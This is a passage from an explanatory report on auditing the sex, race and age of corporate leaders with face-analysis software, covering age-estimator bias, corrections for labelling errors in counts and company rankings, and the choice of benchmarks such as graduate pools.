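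The program could also help find photographs of the wrong person. If a biography uses "she" and the program labels the portrait male, someone should check both. At 97% accuracy, the program's errors would produce about 216 such disagreements among the 2017 study's 7,207 photographs, which one person could check in a day or two. The comparison wouldn't catch a photograph of a different woman with the same name.

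### Average error and steady error

Developers usually summarise an age estimator's performance as its mean absolute error, the average number of years by which it misses, ignoring whether each estimate is too high or too low. Bias is the average error with the signs left in. If person *i* is $a_i$ years old and the program estimates $\hat{a}_i$, then for *n* people

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{a}_i - a_i| \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{a}_i - a_i)$$

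A negative bias means that people's estimated ages are too low on average.

Suppose a program is tested on 80 people under 50 and 20 people over 60. Its estimates for the younger people are each off by two years, half too high and half too low, and its estimates for the older people are all eight years too low. The mean absolute error is (80 × 2 + 20 × 8) / 100, or 3.2 years, and the bias is −1.6 years. Both figures look small, but the program would be useless for counting older directors, and an auditor would need the bias for each age group to find this out.

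### The official American tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests age estimators from companies and universities by comparing their estimates with ages in government records. NIST reported that the best program in its 2014 test, which used a collection of visa photographs, came within five years of the true age for 67% of people and had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported that the lowest mean absolute error on the same collection had fallen to 3.1 years.

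The current tests mainly check whether software can tell if someone is old enough to buy alcohol or use a website. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore summarize accuracy for people aged 18 to 24, few of whom run large companies. But they also give the bias at each age from 14 to 52, by sex and region of birth. The next table shows the bias at age 50 for three algorithms they added in August and September 2024. The photographs come from immigration offices and have plain backgrounds, so of NIST's four collections they are probably the most like corporate portraits.

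| Region of birth | Neurotechnology, women | Neurotechnology, men | Nominder, women | Nominder, men | Jumio, women | Jumio, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | −5.7 | −3.8 | −3.2 | −1.5 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| West Africa | −6.7 | −5.8 | −5.0 | −3.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| East Asia | −9.8 | −5.9 | −5.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| South Asia | −8.4 | −5.2 | −4.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| South-East Asia | −7.5 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
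| Eastern Europe | −3.0 | −2.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The Neurotechnology algorithm underestimated the age of 50-year-old women born in East Asia by almost ten years on average. Its bias was only +0.3 years for 22-year-old women from the same region, so a test limited to people that young would have missed the problem. The bias was −4.9 years by age 30 and −9.3 by age 40.

Jumio's much smaller biases show that such large underestimates are avoidable. But large errors in both directions can cancel out, so a bias near zero doesn't mean individual estimates are accurate.

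Newer algorithms aren't always more accurate for older people. One from Youverse, added to the results in August 2025, had a mean absolute error of 6.5 years for women born in East Asia aged 32 and 12.2 years for those aged 52. For men born in Eastern Europe, the error rose only from 3.3 to 4.9 years.

These detailed tables stop at age 52, but the median age was 56 among the S&P 500 executives whose ages Bermiss and colleagues could look up. NIST's six regions also leave out Latin America, Western Europe and the United States. An auditor of American or Western European boards would have to guess the bias for most board members.

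Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were both falling among the newest algorithms. However, some of the lowest reported errors apply only to narrow sets of photographs. In January 2026, the chief executive of the British company Yoti highlighted an error of 1.71 years, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. That result was for white men aged 18 to 30 in police mugshots of a particular resolution, so it provides very little evidence of how accurate the estimate would be for a 63-year-old finance chief.

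### What five years does to a cut-off of 60

The 2017 study divided leaders into those under 60 and those aged 60 or over. If a program underestimates everyone's age by five years, it wrongly puts all the leaders aged 60 to 64 in the under-60 group.

If ten leaders are aged 48, 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 62, 64 and 67, half of them are 60 or over. After the program subtracts five years from each age, only the 67-year-old remains in the older group, and that group's share falls from 50% to 10%.

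Now suppose the program misses each age by five years but is equally likely to be too high or too low. The mean absolute error is the same, but some leaders in their late fifties move into the older group while others in their early sixties move out of it. On average, the program would put 4.5 of the ten in the older group, close to the correct five. A consistent error in one direction distorts a count like this far more than a random error of the same size.

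An auditor could correct a uniform five-year bias by moving the cut-off to 55, but NIST's results suggest that no single adjustment would work for some algorithms. If Neurotechnology's biases at 60 and above were the same as at 50, a typical man born in Eastern Europe would enter the older group at about 62, and a typical woman born in East Asia at about 70. East Asian companies would then appear to have younger leaders than they do. The 2017 study's network also underestimated age more often for Asian leaders.

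### Correcting ages judged by eye

Bermiss and colleagues needed ages to estimate when each executive had graduated. They had the researcher who coded race also judge age from the photographs, in five-year steps, without a classifier. Yahoo Finance listed the actual year of birth for 2,234 of the executives.

Among the 2,194 executives with both ages available, the actual age was on average 1.3 years higher than the researcher's estimate, but one in ten executives was at least nine years older than estimated.

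To correct the other ages, Bermiss and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others, to 2,192 executives with all the necessary data. It predicts actual age from judged age, sex, ancestry, job, clothing and how broadly the person is smiling. The prediction starts at 24.0 years and adds 0.62 years for each year of judged age, and the other characteristics then adjust it. Those adjustments must average about −2 years for the formula to match the average age in the data, so for a typical executive

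$$\text{corrected age} \approx 21.9 + 0.62 \times \text{judged age}$$

| Judged age | Corrected age |
|---|---|
| 40 | 46.7 |
| 50 | 52.9 |
| 60 | 59.1 |
| 70 | 65.3 |

The formula moves age estimates towards the middle. This is sensible for estimating one person's age, since someone who looks 70 may look old for their age. But it distorts counts based on a cut-off, because a typical executive judged to be 60 now counts as 59. An auditor counting leaders aged 60 or over should estimate each person's chance of being that old and add up the chances.

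The regression accounts for 44.9% of the variation in actual ages. This implies that its predictions typically miss by about 5 years, compared with about 5.7 years for the judged ages after allowing for their average error, so the correction helps only a little. It also relies on an older-looking group, since the executives with known ages looked 54.2 on average, compared with 51.7 for all the executives whose ages the researcher judged.

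Among otherwise similar executives whom the researcher had judged to be the same age, women were about 1.8 years older than men, and East Asian executives were about 1.7 years older than those of European ancestry. Both differences are in the same direction as the larger biases in NIST's tests, so using a person instead of a program wouldn't necessarily remove these biases. South Asian executives were an exception, as they were, if anything, slightly younger than the researcher's judgements implied, although that result could be due to chance.

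An age error of five years mattered little for Bermiss and colleagues' purpose. They assumed that a 60-year-old executive had graduated in 1982 and a 55-year-old in 1987. They estimated that Black students made up 3.2% of graduates from the leading colleges in 1982 and 3.5% in 1987.

### Faces with self-reported details

A better test collection would record what people report about themselves when they are photographed. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, 2025) introduced such a collection, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, with people who consented to take part. Its annotators outline any bystanders who didn't consent.

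Each participant gives an age in years and chooses one or more sets of pronouns, including "they" and "ze", or declines to answer. They also report one or more regions their ancestors came from. Researchers can calculate a sex classifier's errors separately for people who use different pronouns, although pronouns alone don't identify who is transgender.

The collection also records the month of each photograph, so a researcher can tell whether a program underestimated someone's age or correctly judged their age in an old photograph. Participants report their natural skin tone separately from how it looks in the picture, along with their hairstyle, make-up and lighting. Researchers can use these details to test the explanations that *Gender Shades* left open. For example, if a classifier mislabels darker-skinned women mainly when their hair is short, skin colour alone can't be the cause.

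The participants appear in ordinary places, and some are dancing or cooking. An auditor would still need a sample of retouched company portraits, with ages and pronouns reported by the executives, to know how well a program works on a leadership page.

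## How labelling errors distort counts and company rankings

Suppose 40 of 1,000 executives are Black, and a classifier identifies Black executives with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. These rates are optimistic, since Greenwald and colleagues achieved similar ones for borrowers only after people had reviewed every picture. The classifier finds 36 of the 40 Black executives. It also wrongly labels 2% of the other 960, or about 19 people, as Black. The audit therefore counts 55 executives, or 5.5%, as Black, but about a third of them aren't.

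If π is the true share and *p* is the share that the classifier reports, then

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

In a group of 1,000 executives, 40 of whom are Black, the classifier misses 10% of the Black executives and mislabels 2% of the others as Black. It therefore misses 4 Black executives but wrongly adds about 19 other people, and reports about 55 Black executives instead of 40. With the same error rates, it would undercount Black executives if their true share were above about 17%.

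| True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 28.4% |
| 50% | 46.0% |

The classifier's estimate equals the true share at about 17%. It overcounts below that level and undercounts above it, so differences between industries or countries look smaller than they are.

### Working backwards from the predicted share

An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

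$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example this gives (0.0552 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 4%, which is correct. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews it for a newer use, in which one language model grades another's answers and sometimes makes mistakes.

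The denominator measures how informative the labels are. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random, where the formula has no solution. A small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator.

In the 2017 study, the network labelled 3.6% of leaders, or about 260 people, "Black". If its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 98%, the formula gives a true share of 1.8%, or about 130 people. If its specificity was 99.5%, the true share was about 3.5%. Chekanov and colleagues reported neither rate, so the true share cannot be determined from the 3.6% alone.

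### Error rates from the wrong pictures

The correction works only if the error rates hold for the photographs in the audit. Rates taken from a developer's test may have been measured on holiday snapshots. If the specificity on the executives' portraits is still 98% but the auditor uses a different figure, the corrected count will be wrong.

| Specificity the auditor assumes | "Corrected" share (true share 4%) |
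|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 4.0% |
| 97% | 2.9% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 94% | −0.6% |

An auditor can see that a negative share is wrong, but could mistake 0.6% for a real result. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less for a small group. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimated share only from 4.0% to 4.5%.

Comparisons are even less reliable, because error rates can differ between the countries or companies being compared. Suppose 5% of executives are Black in one country and 4% in another, and that specificity is 98% in the first but 95% in the second, perhaps because the second has many Indian executives whom the classifier mistakes for Black. The classifier would label 6.4% of executives as Black in the first country and 8.4% in the second, reversing the true order. If the auditor corrects both figures using the first country's error rates, they become 5.0% and 7.3%,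 which leaves the order wrong and widens the false gap from 2.0 to 2.3 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real data. He compared how accurately two language models answered biology questions, using a third model as the grader and correcting for its mistakes with one set of error rates for both. The corrected comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model, because the grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model before sharing them, though that reduces the labour saved by sharing. For an audit, this would mean checking photographs from each country at least once.

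*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares the formula above with a simpler correction, which uses the share of people with each label who are in the group being counted. In the running example, 65% of people labelled Black are Black, as are 0.4% of everyone else. Multiplying each percentage by the proportion of executives it applies to, then adding the results, also recovers the 4%. This correction is more precise than the formula if the auditor has checked the labels of a random sample of the same executives.

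Suppose the true share doubles to 8% the next year and the auditor keeps using the old figures. The classifier would report 9.0%, and the simpler correction would turn this into 6.3%, missing more than two fifths of the increase. A larger test sample in the first year would not help. The inverted formula still gives 8% if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, but they may have shifted if companies changed photographers.

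### What happens at a single company

At a company with 15 leaders, errors have little chance to average out. If none of the leaders is Black, each has a 2% chance of being labelled Black, so the company has a 26% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵) of appearing to have at least one Black leader. In the 2017 study, one such label was enough to take an all-White company out of the "biased" class on race.

If exactly one of the 15 is Black, the audit shows none when the classifier misses that person (10%) and makes no mistake about the other 14 (75%). The chance of both is 7.5%.

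These figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent, which is doubtful when one photographer took all of a company's portraits in the same light. Errors would then cluster by company, so fewer companies would have any errors, but those that did would have more of them.

A rough calculation shows how labelling errors can distort a list of companies without Black leaders. Suppose each of the 484 companies in the 2017 study had 15 leaders, and that 4% of all leaders were Black and scattered among the companies at random. About 262 companies would have no Black leader. The audit would list about 207 companies, including 13 by mistake, and omit 69 that belonged on the list. Real companies differ more than this, so the numbers are only illustrative.

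Someone at one of the 13 would have good reason to complain, but the 69 are less likely to. On the same assumptions, a company whose page shows a single "Black" label has about a one-in-three chance of having no Black leader.

Inverting the formula can't correct these scores. For a team of 15 with one "Black" label, it gives 5.3%, or 0.8 of a person, and for a team with none, it gives minus 0.3 of a person. A better classifier would help, but its specificity would have to reach 99.7% to bring the 26% down to 5%.

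### Why rankings reward lucky errors

Suppose 100 companies each have exactly three women among 15 leaders, and a sex classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Every company's true share is 20%, but the labels would typically spread them out like this:

| Leaders labelled female | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0–7% | 2 |
| 2 | 13% | 14 |
| 3 | 20% | 48 |
| 4 | 27% | 27 |
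| 5 | 33% | 8 |
| 6 or more | 40% or more | 1 |

Even if every company had the same true share of women in leadership, random labelling errors alone could make the top-ranked company appear to have six times as many women as the bottom-ranked one. In practice companies do differ, so a ranking also contains real information. But the company ranked first usually has both a high true share and errors in its favour, so its predicted share is too high on average.

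At the 18 companies that the 2017 study listed as having the highest predicted shares of women, the network overcounted women at 12 and undercounted them at one. Chekanov and colleagues also listed the 18 American companies with the highest predicted shares of Black leaders, along with the actual shares, but they don't explain how they determined the actual shares. The prediction matches the actual share at nine companies, is too high at six and is too low at three, so the list as a whole is fairly accurate.

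The ranking of companies is less reliable. Ally Financial was among the top four by predicted share, at 18%, and Illinois Tool Works was close behind at 17%. Both had an actual share of 9%, the lowest of the 18 companies. One wrong label can cause an error this large, because on a team of 11 it raises the share from 9% to 18%.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it in rankings of AI models, where the luck comes from which tasks a test happens to include. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 programming tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%. By re-ranking the models on many smaller random sets of tasks, the researchers estimated that the winning score was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The researchers could not distinguish between the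 top 13 of the 173 models with any confidence.

Chance errors average out far less over the 15 faces on a leadership page than over 500 tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because an audit includes every leader and chance affects only the labels.

An auditor can respond by ranking companies less finely. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 large American employers. They sent each company up to 1,000 fictitious job applications under names that suggested Black or white applicants, and measured how much more often it contacted the white applicants. Even with so many applications, the estimate for any one company was noisy. They gave a wrong ordering of two companies four times the weight of a right one, so they needed at least 80% confidence to put one company above another.

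Under that rule, the 97 companies fell into only three grades, which had an expected correlation of 0.21 with the companies' true ranking. Using each company's industry as well gave four grades and raised the correlation to 0.32, with about 5% of pairs in the wrong order. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) named the companies in a later version. An audit with 15 photographs per company has much less data, but Chekanov and colleagues gave each company its own rank without any measure of uncertainty.

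Checking the leaders of the top ten companies by hand, only about 150 people, would remove most of the companies that ranked there because of labelling errors. It wouldn't find companies that errors had pushed down the list, so an auditor who wants to criticise the bottom ten should check those too.

### A total that is too low

The misclassification formula can also test whether published figures are consistent. Chekanov and colleagues gave the sex network's accuracy on the leadership photographs as 75.5%, so it mislabelled 24.5% of people. If it made mistakes about women and men equally often, the predicted share of women would be

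$$p = 0.755\,\pi + 0.245\,(1-\pi) = 0.245 + 0.51\,\pi$$

At 75.5% accuracy, the network would label 24.5% of men female, so the expected share of photographs labelled female can't fall below 24.5%, even if the collection contains no women. Yet the study reports 21.2% women. With 7,207 photographs, chance would move the result by only about one percentage point in either direction. The stated uncertainty in the accuracy, 2.5 points, doesn't close the gap either, because at 78% accuracy the minimum would still be 22%, and any women in the collection would raise the expected figure.

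The network's error rates could have differed between women and men. If 20% of the leaders were women, an accuracy of 75.5% and a female-labelled share of 21.2% would mean that the network found only 42% of the women and labelled 16% of the men female. Those rates are possible but hard to reconcile with the study's comparison of predicted and actual shares of women, which were both 47% at BNP Paribas and L'Oréal. With those error rates, the network would be expected to label about 28% of the leaders at these two companies female. Selection by ranking seems unlikely to explain exact matches at five of the 18 companies.

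The 21.2% could also be a count of labels that people assigned, not the network's predictions. Chekanov and colleagues say that every photo had a label for company, sex and race, but not who or what assigned the labels. But they also say that nobody had cross-checked the output for most companies, which would have been easy with a full set of hand labels. Or they may have measured accuracy on a smaller and harder set of photographs than the one used for the total.

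It is unclear from the paper whether people or the network assigned the labels. If people did, 21.2% is probably close to the truth. If the network did, the figure could still be close, but only if the many men it labelled as women roughly offset the many women it missed.

### Errors linked to the outcome

Auditors often compare groups as well as count them, and labelling errors affect comparisons differently from counts. Greenwald and colleagues show this with loan applications on Lendio, though in their study the faulty labels came from names and addresses (BISG), and the image-based labels served as the standard. Using image-based labels, lenders approved 8.5% of applications from non-Black applicants and 6.2% from Black applicants, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Using BISG labels, the rates were 8.3% and 7.0%, a gap of 1.3 points.

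Splitting the applicants by both measures shows where the missing point went.

| BISG label | Image-based label | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 5.6% |
| Black | Non-Black | 8.7% |
| Non-Black | Black | 6.7% |
| Non-Black | Non-Black | 8.5% |

Nearly half of the applicants whom BISG labelled Black were non-Black by the image-based measure, and lenders approved 8.7% of their applications. Including them raised the apparent approval rate for Black applicants. Greenwald and colleagues express this as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If BISG gets the overall share of Black applicants right, then

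$$\text{actual rate} - \text{BISG rate} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{approval},\ \text{Black} - \text{BISG probability})}{\text{share of applicants who are Black}}$$

Here "Black" is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for anyone else, so the second term in the brackets is BISG's error for that person. The error is positive for Black applicants whom BISG misses and negative for others whom it wrongly counts as Black. Approvals were more common among those wrongly counted as Black, so the covariance is negative and BISG overstates the approval rate for Black applicants.

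Some of this would happen even if the errors were unrelated to approval, because mixing two groups makes them look more alike. The approval rates in the table imply that random errors of the same frequency would have left a gap of about 1.0 points. But BISG tended to miss Black applicants in richer areas with fewer Black residents, and lenders approved a larger share of their applications than of those from the Black applicants it identified. This link between errors and approval offset part of the narrowing, so the measured gap was 1.3 points.

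Greenwald and colleagues compared Black applicants' approval rates at each of 101 lenders using BISG and an image-based measure of race. The average difference was close to zero, but BISG made some lenders look much better than the image-based measure did and others much worse. In the Paycheck Protection Program data, BISG tended to understate lending to Black borrowers, particularly by online lenders. Ranking lenders by BISG would therefore have penalised online lenders for the kind of customers they had.

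When labelling errors are linked to an outcome, the estimated effect can have the opposite sign to the true one. This happened in one simulation in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) when the researchers used a classifier's labels without correction. Only two of the four methods tested gave reliable estimates, and both used information about the outcome to correct the labels.

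Labelling errors could reverse the result of a study of women leaders and profits. Suppose women hold 25% of posts at less profitable companies and 20% at more profitable ones, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of women at both. Suppose also that the more profitable companies pay for heavier retouching, which makes the classifier label 15% of their men female, compared with 5% elsewhere. The classifier would then label 26% of leaders female at the less profitable companies and 30% at the more profitable ones. Because of the retouching, a researcher would wrongly conclude that companies with more women leaders make more money.

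### Correcting a total with a checked sample

An auditor can avoid borrowed error rates by finding out the true category of a random sample of the executives in the audit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simple way to combine this sample with the classifier's labels:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{labelled share of everyone} - (\text{labelled share of sample} - \text{true share of sample})$$

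Suppose the audit has 7,000 pictures, the classifier labels 5.5% of them Black, and the auditor checks 500 at random. With the error rates used earlier, about 28 of the 500 will be labelled Black and about 20 will actually be Black. The labelled share is therefore 1.5 points too high in the sample, and subtracting 1.5 from 5.5 gives a corrected estimate of 4% for the full set.

The auditor could also ignore the classifier and report the 20 in 500, which is 4% too. The advantage of using the labels is precision. Give each person an error of +1 if the classifier wrongly labels them Black, −1 if it misses them, and 0 if it is right. When the 7,000 pictures are the whole population of interest, the 95% margin of error is about

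$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{500}}$$

The variance of the classifier's errors is 0.023, which gives a margin of 1.3 points. Without the classifier, the auditor has to use the variance in whether a person is Black, which is 0.038 and gives a margin of 1.7 points. An auditor who relied on checking alone would need to check roughly 800 people to reach a margin of 1.3 points.

This improvement is modest, and a worse classifier would reverse it. At 95% specificity, the errors would vary more than the thing the auditor wants to measure, and the margin would be 2.0 points, worse than ignoring the labels. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the labels less weight when they are less informative. The best weight lowers the margin from 1.3 to about 1.1 points at 98% specificity, and from 2.0 to about 1.4 at 95%.

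Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the unweighted method is also more precise than estimating sensitivity and specificity from the checked sample and inverting the formula. The 500 people include only about 20 Black executives, so the estimate of sensitivity is very rough.

The auditor can do better by choosing whom to check. In design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced for researchers who label texts automatically, people can have different chances of selection as long as the researcher sets those chances and records them. The corrected value for each person is

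$$\text{prediction} + \frac{\text{true value} - \text{prediction}}{\text{chance of being checked}}$$

for those in the sample, and just the prediction for everyone else. Someone with a 5% chance of selection stands in for 20 people, so their error counts 20 times. The method needs no assumption about how or why the classifier makes mistakes, and researchers can use the corrected values to study relationships as well as totals.

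In the running example, the classifier labels about 386 of the 7,000 people Black, and a third of those labels are wrong. An auditor could check 150 of the people labelled Black and 350 of the others, instead of 500 people at random.

| Method, with 500 people checked | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Checked sample alone | 1.7 |
| Inverting the formula | 1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.3 |
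| The same, with the best weight | 1.1 |
| Checking more of those labelled Black | 0.7 |

The last figure is a little optimistic. The 350 others would include only one or two Black executives whom the classifier missed, and finding one more or fewer would noticeably change the result.

Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, applied design-based supervised learning to images, including protest photographs and pictures shared on Twitter. They found that ignoring even the few errors of a highly accurate system could seriously bias a study's results. The method isn't specific to protests, so an auditor could use it on executives' portraits.

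### What counts as checking

All of these methods treat the checked answers as correct. If the auditor wants to measure self-identified race, those answers can't come from someone looking at the same photographs. In a check against other records, the researcher who coded S&P 500 executives by hand had missed almost a third of the Hispanic executives. An audit corrected with that researcher's labels would undercount Hispanic executives to the same degree, and its margin of error would make the count look more reliable than it was.

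*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a way to partly correct labelling errors. A classifier labels everyone, human coders label a random sample, and a more reliable source labels a random part of that sample. The method uses the more reliable labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected coders' labels to correct the classifier's. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the more reliable labels, when the coders' labels were informative enough to help.

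For an audit, the executives themselves would be the more reliable source. An auditor could have two people code 500 portraits and then ask 150 of those executives how they identify. Many won't reply, which is a serious weakness because the methods depend on knowing each person's chance of being checked. If Black executives are more willing to answer than White ones, the corrected total will be too high, and the auditor won't be able to detect the error from the formulas.

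A checked sample corrects totals, but it does little to correct the scores of individual companies. A sample of 500 out of 7,000 people includes about one leader per company. Even for an industry with 600 leaders, it would include only about 43 of them, and an estimated share of 4% would have a margin of error of more than four percentage points. To correct the score of one company with 15 leaders, an auditor has to check all 15, which makes the classifier unnecessary for that company.

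## Why under-representation does not by itself show discrimination

Suppose an auditor checks all 15 leaders of a company by hand and finds that three are women and none is Black. The counts are exact, but the auditor still needs a benchmark to call 20% women too low. To blame the company, the auditor also needs to know which decisions led to that share and when the company made them.

### National benchmarks in the 2017 study

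Chekanov and colleagues compared each company with the country where it is based. For women, they used the female share of the national labour force, which ranged from 42% to 48% in the countries they listed. A labour force includes school leavers in their first job, while most executives have decades of experience.

Bermiss and colleagues suggest looking at who was studying business when today's executives were young. In 1986–87, women received 47% of American bachelor's degrees in business and management but only 33% of the master's degrees. Women held 24% of the S&P 500 executive posts in the study. They were under-represented by either benchmark, by 22 points compared with the female share of the American labour force but by only 9 points compared with the female share of those master's degrees.

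For Black leaders, Chekanov and colleagues gave two benchmarks for each American company: the US population, which is 13% Black, and the population of the company's home state.

| Company | Black share of leaders | Home state or district | Black share of its population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | 23% | District of Columbia | 46% |
| Delta Air Lines | 15% | Georgia | 31% |
| Chevron | 14% | California | 6% |
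| Target | 15% | Minnesota | 6% |

All four companies exceed the national figure. Compared with their home states, Fannie Mae and Delta have about half the expected share of Black leaders, and Chevron and Target have more than twice the expected share.

Large American companies recruit executives from all over the country, so the population of a company's home state is probably a worse benchmark than the national population. Chekanov and colleagues reported no correlation between the demographics of companies' leaders and those of their home states, alongside their suggestion of "immense" bias. But companies that recruited nationally and treated everyone fairly would show no correlation either.

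Choosing a population to compare against is even harder for multinationals. Chekanov and colleagues compared the leadership of Eaton, an electrical equipment maker, with the population of Ireland, because the company is legally based there. Eaton's leadership was 17% Black and Ireland's population was 1.4% Black, a twelvefold over-representation. But Eaton runs its business largely from Ohio, and Black leaders were only slightly over-represented compared with the American population.

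### Appointments made years earlier

Even with the right benchmark, a head count mixes recent appointments with old ones. Suppose a share *r* of leaders leaves each year, women and men leave at the same rate, and women fill a share *h* of the vacancies. If women start with a share $s_0$ of the posts, their share after *t* years is

$$s_t = h + (s_0 - h)(1 - r)^t$$

If women start with 20% of a company's leadership posts, a tenth of the leaders leave each year, and the company gives women half of the vacancies, their share reaches only 32% after five years and 40% after ten. If women start with 40% of the posts at another company with the same turnover, and it stops appointing women altogether, their share is also 32% after two years.

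An audit could give two companies the same score even if one has appointed women and men equally for five years and the other has appointed no women in the last two years. Appointment dates, which many companies publish, would show the difference.

### Comparing executives with graduates of their own age

Bermiss and colleagues built a benchmark that accounts for both qualifications and timing. They argued that large companies hire promising graduates and then develop them for 20 to 40 years, so today's executives reflect past graduates rather than today's population.

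The pool of qualified graduates came from the *New York Times* list of 100 leading colleges (58 public universities and 42 private institutions). It also included graduates of Morehouse and Spelman, two historically Black colleges, because racial discrimination had affected where Black students went to college. Together, the 102 colleges awarded about 23% of all American bachelor's degrees in 1987.

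The researchers matched each executive to the class that graduated when the executive was about 22, then averaged the racial make-up of those classes over all the executives. With only two executives, aged 60 and 50, the benchmark would average the class of 1982, which the researchers estimated was 3.2% Black, and the class of 1992, which was 4.3% Black, giving an expected Black share of 3.75%.

The federal figures they used start in 1987, around the time the median executive graduated, so Bermiss and colleagues had to estimate the make-up of the graduating class for nearly half of the executives. They assumed that each minority group's share had grown by the same proportion between 1971 and 1988 as it did between 1988 and 2004:

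$$\text{share in 1971} = \text{share in 1988} \times \frac{\text{share in 1988}}{\text{share in 2004}}$$

For Hispanic graduates, this gives 2.6% × 2.6 / 6.2, or about 1.1%. The years between 1971 and 1988 were filled in with a straight line, and White graduates made up the remainder.

College admissions may not have changed so smoothly. But if the estimates for every class before 1987 were one percentage point too low, correcting them would raise the benchmark by only about half a point. That could reverse a very small gap but would make little difference to a nine-point gap.

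### What changed with the benchmark

The table gives the results, with gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means the group is under-represented. Bermiss and colleagues could identify where 1,958 of the 6,931 executives took their first degree, and analysed those with American and foreign degrees separately.

| Executives | Measure | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
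| All 6,931 | Share of executives | 7.6% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 85.5% |
| | Gap from US population | +1.3 | −9.1 | −15.5 | +24.4 |
| | Gap from graduates | +1.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 1,628 with US degrees | Share of executives | 3.8% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 89.5% |
| | Gap from US population | −2.6 | −7.9 | −16.8 | +28.4 |
| | Gap from graduates | −2.8 | +1.3 | −1.3 | +3.3 |
| 330 with foreign degrees | Share of executives | 24.4% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 67.9% |
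| | Gap from graduates | +17.9 | −1.7 | +2.7 | −18.4 |

When the benchmark is changed, the Black and Hispanic gaps nearly disappear for all executives together. Changing the benchmark moved the gap by 15.5 points, a much larger effect than that of the labelling errors. Correcting for Hispanic executives whom the coder had missed raised their share by only 0.8 points, from 2.1% to 2.9%.

Labelling errors matter again when the benchmark is close to the count. Without the correction for these errors, the share of Hispanic executives would have been almost one percentage point below the graduate benchmark instead of level with it, and the share of Black executives would have been slightly below it instead of slightly above.

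The close match for all executives is also partly a coincidence, because the graduate benchmark covers only American colleges, while about one in six executives with known degrees studied abroad. Asian executives with American degrees were under-represented, but so many Asian executives had foreign degrees that the group looked slightly over-represented overall. An audit that ignores where a company recruits could easily miss this.

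A gap in percentage points can also understate a shortage when the group is small. Among executives with American degrees, 1.7% were Hispanic, compared with 3.0% of the graduates. The gap is only 1.3 points, but there were over 40% fewer Hispanic executives than expected from their share of the graduates. The shortfall of Asian executives was proportionally about as large. There were about a third more Black executives than expected.

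### Objections to the graduate benchmark

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the study, but its own tables and caveats suggest several objections.

A graduate benchmark leaves out any exclusion that happened before or during college. Black students were 5.6% of these colleges' graduates in 2019, when Black people made up 13% of the US population. If poor schools or unfair admissions kept some Black students out, using the benchmark means accepting the result as a neutral fact about who was qualified. That is reasonable for judging how a company treated the available graduates, but not for judging whether Americans of different races had an equal chance of becoming executives.

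Companies are also partly responsible for the pool, as Bermiss and colleagues acknowledge, because they decide which colleges to recruit from. A company that recruited only at overwhelmingly White colleges could still match its own graduate pool perfectly. An earlier version of the study, Green and Hand's *Measuring and calibrating the racial/ethnic densities of executives* (2021), had concluded that at least 90% of the under-representation of Black and Hispanic executives arose before companies hired anyone.

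The list of colleges is also open to question. Bermiss and colleagues found the first degrees of 5,470 executives in a second database, and 35% of them came from 78 of the listed colleges. The other 22 listed colleges supplied at most five executives each, so more than 60% of these executives had first degrees from colleges outside the *New York Times* list. The researchers still considered the list a good stand-in for the places where large companies recruit.

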